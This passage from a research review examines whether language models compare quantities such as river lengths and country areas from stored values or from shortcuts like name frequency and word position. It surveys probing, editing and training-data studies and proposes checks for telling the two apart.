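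The probes were more accurate than the models' answers partly because they were trained on 8,000 examples, while the models saw one worked example before answering. Llama-2-7B chose whichever position had held the right answer in that example. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same kind of questions, average accuracy rose from 57.33% to 91.61%, close to the probes' average of about 96%.

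Adding the probe's objective to this training raised the average to 94.83%, 3.22 points above ordinary fine-tuning. This objective trains the activations to make the larger number easy to read off. Six of the seven models improved, and Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. The gain suggests that clearer internal information helps a model to answer, but the researchers note that they did not alter that information while a model was answering. The study also does not directly show whether a model uses a river's length when nobody has written it down.

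In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) altered activations as models compared quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Their scoring included a safeguard that the birth-year study lacked. They worked out in advance what the answer should be after each intervention, and chose the interventions so that half should change the answer and half should not. An intervention that reversed every answer would therefore score 50%, the same as chance.

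A model could compare two lengths by converting both to a common scale, or by weighing two rough cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the cues favor opposite answers and almost cancel out. In a comparison of these accounts, interventions on the two cues produced the predicted answer more often than interventions on the converted lengths, although both beat chance.

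The models' preferences gave the same result. For nearly equal lengths, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one answer, while the two cues explained 76%. So even when both quantities are in the prompt, a model may represent their sizes in its activations but produce its answer mostly from cruder cues. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that they could only rank the explanations they tried. A similar test on France and Brazil could compare how well area, population and fame explain a model's answer.

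### Changing the stored value

Changing activations affects one answer at a time. A more demanding test is to change the model's weights so that it stores a different value, and see whether its comparisons change too. *Propagation and Pitfalls* (Hua, Guo and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to this. One of its questions is whether the Chicago Blackhawks or the Pittsburgh Penguins have won more Stanley Cups. The Blackhawks had won six and the Penguins five. The researchers swapped such facts between the entities being compared and checked whether the model's answer changed to match.

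Three methods gave models called Tülu the new facts. Two changed the models' weights: fine-tuning on sentences that state the new facts, and MEMIT, which alters the weights in the layers assumed to store facts. The third put the new facts in the prompt. The table gives the share of correct answers to comparative questions that changed to the new correct answer.

| Model | Method | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
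|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Facts in the prompt | 41.4% | 54.0% |
| 7B | Fine-tuning | 14.1% | 51.0% |
| 7B | MEMIT | 34.4% | 3.6% |
| 13B | Facts in the prompt | 51.5% | 66.3% |
| 13B | Fine-tuning | 19.1% | 30.8% |
| 13B | MEMIT | 41.5% | 18.7% |
| 33B | Facts in the prompt | 74.9% | 84.9% |
| 33B | Fine-tuning | 12.9% | 24.9% |

MEMIT's results for direct answers look better than they are. It often failed to make the new facts more likely than the old ones, and it damaged the models. The 7B model's reasoning supported its final answer in 73.8% of comparative questions before the edits and in 0.7% afterwards. When a question names only two candidates, a damaged model that stops giving its old answer may well give the new one by chance. The 34.4% figure also comes from only about 128 questions, because the 7B model answered so few correctly before the edits.

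The fine-tuning results are more informative. Fine-tuning usually did make the new facts more likely than the old ones, but direct comparisons matched the new facts less than a fifth of the time. The models may not use these facts when they compare. Or, as Hua and colleagues think, fine-tuning may have taught them to repeat a sentence without changing what they had stored about the team. A comparison that doesn't change after an edit is therefore weak evidence that a model compares without using stored values, unless it also gives the new value when asked for it in different words.

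Even if the comparison changes to match the new total, there could be a simpler cause. Training a model on sentences about the Penguins' six titles may strengthen the link between the team and winning in general. A useful control would be to change the Penguins' total from five to four, which should not change the answer.

More recent editing studies mostly test chains of facts instead of comparisons. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses questions that need two facts in sequence, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses questions that need up to four. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to edit an entity's value and then test comparisons involving that entity.

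Comparisons would suit such a test well, because one edit gives many predictions. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) uses "ripple effects" to mean the other facts that should change after an edit, such as a footballer's league when he joins a new team. If an edit changed the Rhine's length from 1,230 to 2,000 kilometres, the model should rank the Rhine above every river between those lengths, and the Rhine's other comparisons should stay the same. A model that had only learned to associate the Rhine with being long would probably also start ranking it above the Danube, which is longer than 2,000 kilometres.

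## How does training text teach a model to compare or to guess?

A model learns both facts and shortcuts from the same text. The clearest evidence of how this happens comes from Chan and colleagues, who trained small models on text they had mixed themselves. At first, every model favoured the country mentioned more often. Models whose text contained enough comparison sentences later picked the right country, while the others picked whichever name came in a certain position.

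### Small models on chosen text

The models used the GPT-2 architecture with 163 million parameters. The researchers trained each one for two passes over about a billion tokens, nearly all of them ordinary text from OLMo-2's training data. Models this small don't learn to compare countries from ordinary text alone, so the researchers added sentences such as "among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is Brazil". These made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the text.

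To test a model, they gave it the same kind of sentence without the last word and checked which of the two countries it gave the higher probability. They tested every pair in both orders and trained three models on each mix.

Sentences like this are about 20 tokens long, so the 1% mix could hold roughly 500,000 of them and the 0.01% mix about 5,000. There are 23,220 pairs of countries, so most can't have appeared in the 0.01% mix.

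### Measuring what a model goes by

The researchers saved a copy of each model every 200 training steps. For each copy they fitted a logistic regression that predicts its choices, much like the one Lehmann and colleagues used on finished models:

P(model picks the first name) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + f log(c₁/c₂) + w log(v₁/v₂))),

where the c's are the number of times the model has read each name so far, and the v's are the countries' true areas. For "France and Brazil", the first logarithm is positive and the second is negative. Swapping the names reverses both signs but leaves b unchanged, so b captures any habit of picking the first or last name. Chan and colleagues also tried population, GDP and how often the two names appear together, but mentions, position and area gave the best fit.

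The importance of each factor is the drop in the regression's accuracy when that factor is removed. If the regression correctly predicts 90% of a model's choices with all three factors and 75% without mentions, mentions have an importance of 15 percentage points.

This measure underrates area and mentions because larger countries tend to be mentioned more. If a model always picked the larger country, the regression could still predict about 71% of its choices from mentions without using area, so area would score only about 29 points. If a model always picked the last name, position would score 50, because the other variables could predict its choices no better than chance. A higher score for position than for area therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies more on position.

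### Three phases

| Comparison sentences | What the model goes by, in order | When area starts to matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Mentions, position | Never |
| 0.01% | Mentions, position | Never |
| 0.1% | Mentions, position, area | About step 2,500 |
| 1% | Mentions, area | Within the first 1,000 steps |

Training lasted 7,560 steps. In all four mixes, mentions mattered most at step 200, and their importance had faded by step 1,000. Step 200 was the first measurement, so the real peak may have come earlier. With 1% comparison sentences, area reached an importance of 18 points by the end of training.

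Chan and colleagues suggest that a model learns whichever useful pattern is easiest to learn at the time. It can learn which names are common from how often they appear in the training text. Copying a name from earlier in the sentence requires learning something about sentence structure, but it gives the right answer half the time on the comparison sentences. Comparing areas requires information about more than 200 countries.

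The researchers conclude that a model needs a certain density of comparison text to reach the third phase, but their results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that it needs a certain total amount. The model trained on the 0.1% mix had read about 655,000 tokens of comparison sentences by step 2,500, when area began to matter. The 0.01% model read only about 200,000 in its whole training. It might have learned to go by area if trained four times as long, and a run of that length would show whether density itself matters.

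### Evening out the mentions

A few countries get most of the mentions in ordinary text. In the 0.1% mix, the most-mentioned country was mentioned about 6,800 times as often as the least-mentioned one. Chan and colleagues made new mixes in which the ordinary text, the comparison sentences or both mentioned every country about equally often. When both were evened out, the ratio fell to 11.

Evening out how often names appeared in the ordinary text made the first phase much weaker, and doing the same in the comparison sentences as well almost removed it. The design partly guarantees this, since a model can't favour the more common name when all names are about equally common. More interestingly, area began to matter earliest, and mattered most, when names were evened out in both kinds of text. Comparisons of GDP showed the same pattern. For people's birth years, evening out the comparison sentences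 had the larger effect on the first phase, perhaps because ordinary text rarely mentions most people.

Evening out the text stopped the shortcut from working, but it also gave the models far more to read about obscure countries, which alone could explain why they learned faster. The least-mentioned country had 26 mentions in the ordinary text, while almost every country had around 10,000 in the even version. Chan and colleagues also point out that choosing text in this way changes its topics, for example by replacing articles on American politics with ones about fruit in Madagascar.

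### The pairs left out of training

The run with withheld pairs described earlier, which used the 1% mix, shows that memorisation can't be the whole explanation for how a model answers comparisons after reading 500,000 comparison sentences.

This result doesn't show that the model stored areas. Large countries complete the phrase "the larger country is" more often than small ones that appear in equally many comparisons. A model could therefore get many of the withheld pairs right by picking whichever name it has seen more often after that phrase. In the regression, its answers would appear to depend on area, although it had learned only a word association. This rule would also produce errors in favor of well-known countries, which appeared in more of the comparison sentences. For example, the model might choose France over Brazil because it had seen France after the phrase more often.

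Chan and colleagues found that their models stayed more accurate when the right answer was the better-known country, even late in training. That fits the rule, but it also fits a model that stores areas and still has some preference for familiar names. Asking for the smaller country, or for a country's area as a number, would help distinguish the two explanations. The small models were trained and tested on the same sentence pattern, so success on the test isn't enough to show stored knowledge.

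### The same phases in OLMo-2

The researchers then applied the regression to 26 saved copies of each of four OLMo-2 models, which had trained on ordinary text with no added comparisons. The table shows the models' accuracy at picking the larger country.

| Model | When area starts to matter | Best accuracy in the first 50 billion tokens | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Never | 66.7% | 60.9% |
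| 7B | Never | 68.0% | 64.7% |
| 13B | About 1 trillion tokens | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| 32B | About 400 billion tokens | 61.5% | 84.5% |

In all four models, answers depended first on how often each country was mentioned and later on its position. For the 1B and 7B models, position still mattered at the end of training. Their early scores are close to the roughly 70% expected from always picking the country with more mentions. The 1B model did better after 5 billion tokens than after 4 trillion because a shortcut that often works had been replaced by one that doesn't.

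The model's accuracy fell to 44.3% at one point. Choosing by position alone would give 50%, so the model must also have favored certain countries that were more often the wrong answer.

The 32B model used different strategies for different comparisons. At the end of this stage of training, it was right in both orders for 78.1% of country pairs, and its answer changed with the order for 12.8%. When asked which of two universities has more students, it was right in both orders for only 53.2% of pairs and picked whichever name came first both times for 37.2%.

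Chan and colleagues tested this model on nine comparisons, such as the box office takings of films and the founding dates of universities, and asked each question in both directions. After 9 billion tokens, mentions were the most important factor in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or earlier one. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was picking the more common name regardless of the question. But the importance score alone can't show this, because it would be just as high if the model treated fame as a clue to size and picked the *less* common name when asked for the smaller one.

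Only the experiments with small models show cause and effect here, because the researchers changed the training text and the phases changed with it. The amount of comparison text affects whether a small model moves beyond its shortcuts, and the distribution of mentions affects how strong the first shortcut is. Nobody changed the text for OLMo-2, and Chan and colleagues say they can't establish what caused its phases. The effect of model size was also only observed, in four models that differed in other ways, such as how much text they processed per step. In both parts of the study, the regression shows what predicts a model's choices, which may not be what produces them.

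### Comparing facts learned separately

The added sentences gave the small models ready-made comparisons, which are rare in ordinary text. It is harder to tell whether a model can compare two values it learned separately.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* shows that a small model can learn to compare facts that its training text never compared. The text stated all 20,000 facts about a set of invented entities, each giving an attribute one of 20 ordered values. The comparisons in the text used only a random 90% of these facts. For the other 10%, the text might give a person's age, for example, but never whether that person was older or younger than anyone else.

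The model eventually compared these people correctly too. This is stronger evidence than Chan and colleagues' withheld pairs. These people's ages were never compared in the training text, so they can't have become associated with the word "older" through comparisons, and the model must have used the ages it had read.

It learned to do this only through "grokking", which means that it began to get new examples right long after it had memorised its training examples. The researchers explain the delay by how much the model has to store. With 7.2 comparisons per fact, memorising everything means storing 18,000 facts and about 130,000 comparisons. A model that looks up two values and compares them needs only the 18,000 facts and a rule. Models learn to memorise sooner, but further training gradually favours the method that requires less storage. Consistent with this explanation, models learned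 to compare sooner when there were more comparisons per fact.

In a harder version, the researchers left out the values of some entities and gave the model only comparisons between them and other entities. The model got 99.3% of the new comparisons right, where guessing would get a third. It also produced most of the missing values when prompted for them directly. So a model can learn values it has never read from comparisons, and Chan and colleagues' models may have learned something like the countries' areas in this way. Prompting those models for the areas would be a good test.

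Allen-Zhu and Li got much worse results with their invented biographies, even though their models could already state the facts. The table shows how much practice helped with two kinds of comparison. University subjects had an arbitrary "luckiness" ranking, which the models had to learn from the examples.

| Comparison | People in the practice questions | Baseline | Answering directly | Writing both facts first |
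|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later birth month | 2,500 | 54.2% | 53.7% | 65.4% |
| Later birth month | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Luckier subject | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

The models in the last column were trained half the time with both facts written out and half the time without. They still got only 55.0% right on subjects when they had to answer directly. They had clearly learned the ranking, since they used it almost perfectly once the subjects were written out. But they couldn't apply it to subjects they had to recall without writing them down, and training them to write out the facts didn't help with that.

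Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. The model that succeeded read facts and comparisons together from the start and trained for a very long time. Allen-Zhu and Li taught the facts first and added the comparisons later, using a method that makes only limited changes to a model's weights. Their subjects also had 100 ranks instead of 20. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Together, the studies show that a model of this type can learn to compare stored values silently, but that knowing the values and practising comparisons doesn't guarantee it.

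Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the 2023 version of GPT-4, which could state celebrities' birth dates 99% of the time. When it compared two birth dates without first writing them down, it was correct for 71.1% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950, but for only 52.3% of those born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that the model was trained on fewer examples from the earlier period. But a model that had stored the dates only approximately would show the same drop, because two people born in the same decade are typically about three years apart, compared with about 17 years for the longer period.

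### Two ways to write down the same fact

The wording of the training text also matters. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) trained existing models on 40 made-up facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lions. They trained one group on plain statements of each fact in ten wordings, and another on short puzzles. A puzzle might say that Copperton is green, that three other cities are red, blue and yellow, and that the capital of Andoria is green.

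To see what the models had learned, the researchers compared two ratios:

comparison ratio = p(Copperton | The capital city of Andoria is) / p(another city | The capital city of Andoria is)

negation ratio = p(Copperton | The capital city of Andoria is) / p(Copperton | The capital city of Andoria is not)

Both ratios should be high if the model has learned the fact. If it has learned only that "Copperton" appears with "capital" and "Andoria", the comparison ratio should still be high, but the negation ratio should be about 1, because adding "not" leaves those words in place.

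After training on plain statements, Llama 3 8B had a comparison ratio of roughly 800,000 (assuming the published logarithms are natural) and a negation ratio of almost exactly 1. It would have been about as likely to name Copperton as the city that is *not* the capital as to name it as the capital. After training on the puzzles, the comparison ratio was about 8 and the negation ratio about 30. The model was far less certain of the answer, but the word "not" now affected its response.

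The researchers then asked questions that required using the facts. For a comparison, they might ask whether Brightwater's or Northbridge's famous animal runs faster. The model has to recall that these are the zebra and the turtle, and combine this with what it had already learned about animals. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Training text | Simple questions | Comparisons | Two facts in a row |
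|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Statements | 100% | 65% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Puzzles | 100% | 84% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Statements | 100% | 61% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Puzzles | 97.5% | 94% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 7B | Statements | 100% | 55% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 7B | Puzzles | 95.0% | 68% | 81.2% |

Plain statements and puzzles both taught the models to answer simple questions, but the puzzles were much better at teaching them to compare. There seem to have been only about 100 comparison questions, so the scores are uncertain by up to ten points either way. That leaves some doubt about the difference for Gemma, but not for the larger Llama. After training on plain statements, the larger model did no better than the smaller one, so its size didn't make up for the lack of puzzles.

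Zhang and colleagues also undid the training one layer at a time. After training on plain statements, the model's answers to simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, but after training on puzzles they depended on changes in the lowest third of the layers, as did its answers to the harder questions. They conclude that models store word associations and facts in different layers.

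That explanation may be right, but the two texts differ in more than co-occurrence. To predict the end of a puzzle, a model has to recall the capital and then find its colour. The puzzles therefore gave the models practice in using facts as well as learning them. This could be why the models did better, even though no puzzle compared animals.

The puzzles also don't remove co-occurrence. Copperton, the right answer, is in every puzzle about Andoria, while a particular wrong city, if the researchers drew them at random, is in only about 16% of them (three out of 19). Within one puzzle, Copperton appears alongside Andoria no more often than the three wrong cities do, but counting which city shares the most passages with Andoria would still give the right answer. The puzzles do remove the chance to learn "Copperton" directly as the next word after "the capital city of Andoria is".

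The facts in this study linked names to other names. The speeds of zebras and turtles came from the models' original training, so the study doesn't show how best to teach a model a new quantity, such as the length of a river.

### Counting names in real training text

With real training text, researchers can usually only count words and see how the counts relate to a model's answers. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by counting how many documents in its training data contained both the subject of a fact and each possible answer. The model answered correctly less often when fewer documents contained both the subject and the right answer.

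They also tried answering from the counts alone. When the options were limited to sensible ones, such as cities for a question about a capital, picking the one that shared the most documents with the subject was right about 60% of the time. GPT-J did no better. The two may have got different questions right, so their equal scores don't show that GPT-J relied on the counts.

Co-occurrence may well have caused some of GPT-J's errors. Asked where Tim Mitchell was born, the model answered London, which appeared with his name in 246 documents, instead of Detroit, which appeared with it in 19. In 38% of its failures, the model preferred a word that co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. Co-occurrence can't account for the other 62%, in which the preferred word did not co-occur more often, because a model that simply followed the counts would never make those mistakes.

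Counting the word "Buffalo" mixes mentions of the city with mentions of the football team. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels every mention of an entity in the English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team", and trains models with up to a billion parameters on the labelled text. Accuracy tracked the number of passages that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer more closely than it tracked page views or the number of mentions of either one alone. The largest model correctly answered 66% of questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions.

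How often the model read a fact did not fully determine whether it learned it. Between one saved copy and the next, the model forgot some facts it had just read more than 1,000 times and learned some it had read fewer than ten times. Among very frequently mentioned facts, those it got right had more passages that named both entities outright, rather than referring to them with a pronoun or description. This suggests that what a passage says matters as well as which entities are in it. Gottesman and colleagues recommend testing this by replacing the indirect mentions with names and training again.

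*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers asked two OLMo models which of two entities is more popular. They combined the answers into a ranking and compared it with how often each entity is mentioned in the models' 7.4 trillion tokens of training text. For the larger model, the rank correlation was 0.795 with this method and 0.753 when the model scored each entity's popularity separately from 0 to 1,000.

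So these models can estimate how often a name appeared in their training text, which they would need to do to use fame as a shortcut. But this question is about popularity, and how much people write about something is good evidence of how popular it is, so using fame here isn't a shortcut. The result doesn't show that the same models would use fame when asked which of two rivers is longer.

The researchers also say that the models' judgements follow the training text more closely than they follow Wikipedia page views. The correlations they report don't establish this, because they measure how well the judgements and the page views each match the training text, but not how well the judgements match the page views.

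### Why the counts can't settle the question

Models do better on names that often appear together. These correlations could support the parrot view, but they could also reflect learned knowledge, since a model would learn how two things are related from passages that mention both. Kang and Choi chose their counts for this reason, citing earlier work which showed that a sentence containing both the subject and the answer of a fact often states the fact.

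Imagine a model that never uses co-occurrence as a shortcut. It either learns a fact properly or doesn't know it. Suppose that each passage mentioning both things has a 1% chance of teaching the model the fact, because many passages don't state it and the model doesn't take in everything it reads. After n passages, the chance that it knows the fact is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This comes to about 10% after 10 passages, 63% after 100 and nearly 100% after 1,000. Accuracy rises steeply with co-occurrence, as it did for GPT-J and the Wikipedia models, even though all of this model's correct answers come from stored knowledge. A model that only followed word associations would produce a similar curve.

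Comparisons add a further difficulty because there are several things to count. For the Danube and the Rhine, one could count passages that mention both rivers, which might compare them directly; passages that contain "Danube" and "longest", which might teach the model to associate the two words; or passages that give the Danube's length, which might teach it a value to compare. A famous river will have high counts for all three, so a correlation between any one count and the model's answers could be due to the others.

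According to *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), the right answer in standard tests is often more obscure than the wrong ones, and the effects of popularity are hard to separate from those of the question's difficulty and the options' plausibility.

The direction of a model's mistakes is more informative than their number. If mentions only help the model learn about each country, its accuracy should depend on how well it knows the two countries, not on which one is the answer. If the model uses mentions as a shortcut, it should do better when the answer is the more familiar country. Chan and colleagues' small models did better in that case.

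Pairs in which the more-mentioned country is larger are easier to judge by area alone. Given the correlation of 0.62 between mentions and area, and again roughly assuming normal distributions, the average difference in area (on a logarithmic scale) is about 1.7 times as large in these pairs as in the others. A model that compared imprecise estimates of area and ignored how often each country is mentioned would therefore also do better on them. A fair test would match the two kinds of pair for difference in area before comparing the model's accuracy on them.

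## Which checks separate knowledge from word association?

A model can pass almost any single check on its comparisons by using a shortcut, so a tester has to combine several checks. It helps to run them all on the same pairs and record the results for each pair. Otherwise, a model could pass one check on pairs of famous lakes and another on pairs of obscure ones without passing both on any pair.

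The table orders the checks by the access they need, from only a file of generated sentences for the first to the model's training text for the last.

| Access | Check | A pass suggests | A failure suggests | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Look up both values | The statement is true | It is false, or too vague to check | Luck or a shortcut |
| Questions to the model | Balanced pairs, both orders, "larger" and "smaller", values stated separately | Something besides fame and position guides the choice | A shortcut decides some of the answers | A cue that nobody measured |
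| Probabilities | Score each statement against its reversed twin | The model favours the true direction | It can't use what it stored with this wording, or stored nothing | Fame |
| Weights | Change one value inside the model | The choice depends on that value | The change missed the value, or the model doesn't use it | The change also affected something related |
| Training text | Test pairs that the text never compares | The model isn't repeating a sentence | It relied on memorised comparisons | A ranking pieced together from other comparisons |

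### Checking the text alone

A checker would first confirm that a statement in NeuroComparatives is still about the two entities in the prompt, which rules out the statement about command staff officers. The checker would then write down the attribute and the direction of the comparison, and look up the attribute's value for each entity. Asking crowd workers is a poor substitute for looking up the values, because they tend to accept whatever sounds plausible.

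If most of the model's false statements rank the more famous entity higher, the model is probably using fame as a shortcut. Random errors would usually rank the more famous entity lower, because it is more often the larger one and an error reverses the true order. But you can't tell from the text alone whether the model has stored the values.

### Claims with no single number behind them

"Kiwifruits are healthier than graham crackers" could be about sugar, fibre or vitamins, and "more reliable" could mean fewer repairs or a longer life. To check such a claim, a tester has to replace it with a narrower one, such as "kiwifruits have less sugar per 100 grams" or "fewer of these blenders need repair within five years". The tester should choose the narrower claim before looking at any results, because afterwards it is easy to find some measure on which the model was right.

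Several measures can settle a claim if they all agree. Suppose that the healthiness of a food is a weighted sum,

H = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_k m_k,

where each m is a measure on which higher is better and each weight w is positive. A food that is ahead on every measure has the higher H whatever the weights are. But kiwifruits have more vitamin C than graham crackers and less protein, so on those two measures the answer depends on the weights. A rater who calls the claim true has chosen the weights as well as checked the facts.

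The same problem affects serious decisions, such as who gets housing or emergency care first. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two homeless households or two emergency patients. They point out that housing policies often put the most vulnerable household first, while the usual measures of a caseworker's success favour the household that would benefit most. A model could assess both vulnerability and benefit correctly, and there might still be no fact about which household should come first.

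A check can use human judgement in place of a measurement, but it then shows only whether the model agrees with the judges. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) used school texts that teachers had compared by how easily students would understand them. They note that these ratings are not the same as students' measured comprehension. A model might agree with the teachers about which text is easier even though students understand the other one better.

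Retrieved sources are most useful when someone has measured the attribute but no database lists it, as with repair rates for kitchen appliances. The source has to cover both products under similar conditions. A survey of one brand's new blenders and another's ten-year-old ones doesn't show which brand is more reliable. Pages that report measurements are better evidence than pages that repeat the claim, because the model may have learned a popular mistake from pages that repeat it. Testers should be free to record that the sources are inconclusive. No published study seems to have tested how well retrieval works for vague comparisons.

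Some comparisons have no correct answer. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two numbers, baby names or invented cities they preferred, using 50 wordings and both orders. Every model chose the larger number in 70% to 79% of comparisons. Four of the five clearly favoured names that begin with a vowel, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the name listed first 82% of the time. So a model can have a strong and repeatable preference even when neither option is correct. One can check how many people agree with such a claim, but not whether it is true.

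### An invented example

Suppose a model has to say which of two lakes is larger. In this example with made-up numbers, the model is right on 90% of pairs in which the more famous lake is larger and on 50% of pairs in which the more famous lake is smaller. The more famous lake is larger in 80% of pairs in a natural sample and in half of the pairs in a balanced set.

| | Natural sample | Balanced set |
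|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% |
| Always picking the more famous lake | 80% | 50% |

Someone who knew nothing about the lakes' sizes could score 80% from fame alone, only two points below the model's 82%. Even with 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about two points, so the model's lead could be luck. On the balanced set the lead is 20 points, so the model must use something besides fame. A test of 100 pairs would be enough to confirm a lead that large, because the margin of error would be about eight points.

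The model probably also uses fame, since it does much better when the more famous item is the correct answer (a risk ratio of 1.8). But the pairs where the more famous item is wrong may be closer in size and so harder to compare, which could explain the difference instead.

The model may not have been guessing when it scored 50% on the misleading pairs. A model that always chose the more famous lake would get all of those pairs wrong, so something pushed this model towards the right answer, or at least away from the famous lake. Asking each question in both orders helps identify the cause. The table describes three models that would all produce the scores above.

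| How the model chooses | Fame right: correct in both orders | Fame wrong: correct in both orders | Fame wrong: answer changes with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sizes for 40% of pairs, fame for 40%, first name for 20% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Correct sizes for 50%, fame for 40%, wrong sizes for 10% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Size and fame with equal weight for 80%, first name for 20% and whenever size and fame conflict | 80% | 0% | 100% |

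The third model has correct size information for 80% of pairs, yet it never answers correctly in both orders when the more famous lake is the wrong answer. Failing when the lakes are swapped therefore shows that position affected the choice, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the size information. Asking for each lake's area separately would reveal that information.

A model that passes the swap test may still be relying on cues other than position. If the areas it states also agree with its choices, including the wrong ones, it more likely used those areas to choose. The best test cases are obscure lakes whose areas the model overstates, because fame can't explain why it ranks them too high.

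Wolfram and Schein used mistakes similarly in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*. GPT-4o made the same mistakes across different wordings and languages, but it often gave conflicting answers to substantially different questions that relied on the same information. Rewording a question is therefore an easier test to pass than asking a different question that relies on the same information.

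### Do the answers fit one ranking?

A model that ranks the Nile above the Danube and the Danube above the Rhine should also rank the Nile above the Rhine. This property is called transitivity. Testing for it requires no reference values, so the test also works for vague attributes.

Pokharel and colleagues use a standard way to count violations. The tester asks about every pair among n items and counts the comparisons sᵢ that each item wins. The number of circular triples, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is

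T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n and n(n² − 4)/24 for even n. If five rivers win 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 comparisons, T is 10 − 9 = 1 and T_max is 5, so the coefficient is 0.8. This is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers can look fairly consistent in a small set. Coin tosses make a quarter of all triples circular, which gives an average coefficient of 0.5 for five rivers but only 0.06 for fifty.

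A perfect consistency score is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that ranks rivers by fame, or even alphabetically, produces no circular triples. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures "cannot detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way". They also found that the model most consistent within a run may not be the most stable between runs. Of three small models, Llama had the fewest circular triples on all four of their datasets, but Qwen produced the most similar rankings from one run to the next.

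Failures are more informative, although some are only noise between close items. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise could explain them. They had seven open models compare 50 US cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life, repeating each question in both orders and four wordings. Suppose a model has one score for each city and adds random noise every time it compares two. If it picks Chicago over Denver 90% of the time and Denver over Boise 80% of the time, it should pick Chicago over Boise at least 90% of the time. In general,

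p(A over C) ≥ max[p(A over B), p(B over C)]

whenever both probabilities on the right are at least one half. The models broke this rule more than such noise would allow in nearly every case, even within a single wording and order.

The violations centred on particular items. With DeepSeek-R1 14B, about 14% of triples that included Denver broke the rule, compared with 6% overall. The model's answers fitted a mixture of rankings. Denver came third in two of them and 41st in the most common one, although it is the 19th largest US city. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise affecting several comparisons at once could look like such a mixture. Either way, a tester who only averaged the answers would miss that the model doesn't rank Denver consistently.

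Three of the seven models had just one ranking of half-lives. A more coherent model may have less knowledge if, as Chawla and colleagues suggest, models with partial knowledge switch between several rankings while models without it have a single uninformative one.

According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), step-by-step reasoning made models' judgements of paired texts more accurate but less transitive. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), where models judged long answers to questions, the rate of transitivity violations ranged from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

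Brocai and Becker explain why an overall consistency rate can mislead. A model may change its answer when two texts of nearly equal difficulty swap places, because they are hard to rank, but this does little harm to the overall ranking. Gemma-3-4B kept its answer after a swap for only 22% of pairs of school texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their final rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

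Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, consistency on widely separated pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy, while consistency on close pairs correlated at only 0.25. Although 12 is a small sample, it makes sense to report the two kinds of pair separately. Inconsistent answers about China and Luxembourg are a more serious problem than inconsistent answers about two countries of similar size.

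For vague attributes, changing the order in which items are presented may be one of the few tests available. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports that in 26 of 30 sets of moral scenarios, changing only this order changed how a model ranked the principles. GPT-5.2 was the most stable of the five models, keeping the same ranking in three of its six sets. A ranking that depends on presentation order is a poor guide to what the model has learned about the subject, even if there is no correct ranking.

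### Asking the same question many times

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a tester can ask one question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes two methods of this kind. SelfCheckGPT treats disagreement between answers as a sign of error. Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, then calculates

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

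where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If a model picks the Danube over the Rhine in all of 15 attempts, H is 0. If it picks the Danube eight times and the Rhine seven times, H is about 0.69, close to the maximum for two options.

These methods can catch an arbitrary guess, but they miss an error that the model repeats. A model that ranks countries by fame will choose France over Brazil every time. Repeated sampling measures how strongly the model prefers an answer, and a shortcut can make that preference as strong as knowing the fact would.

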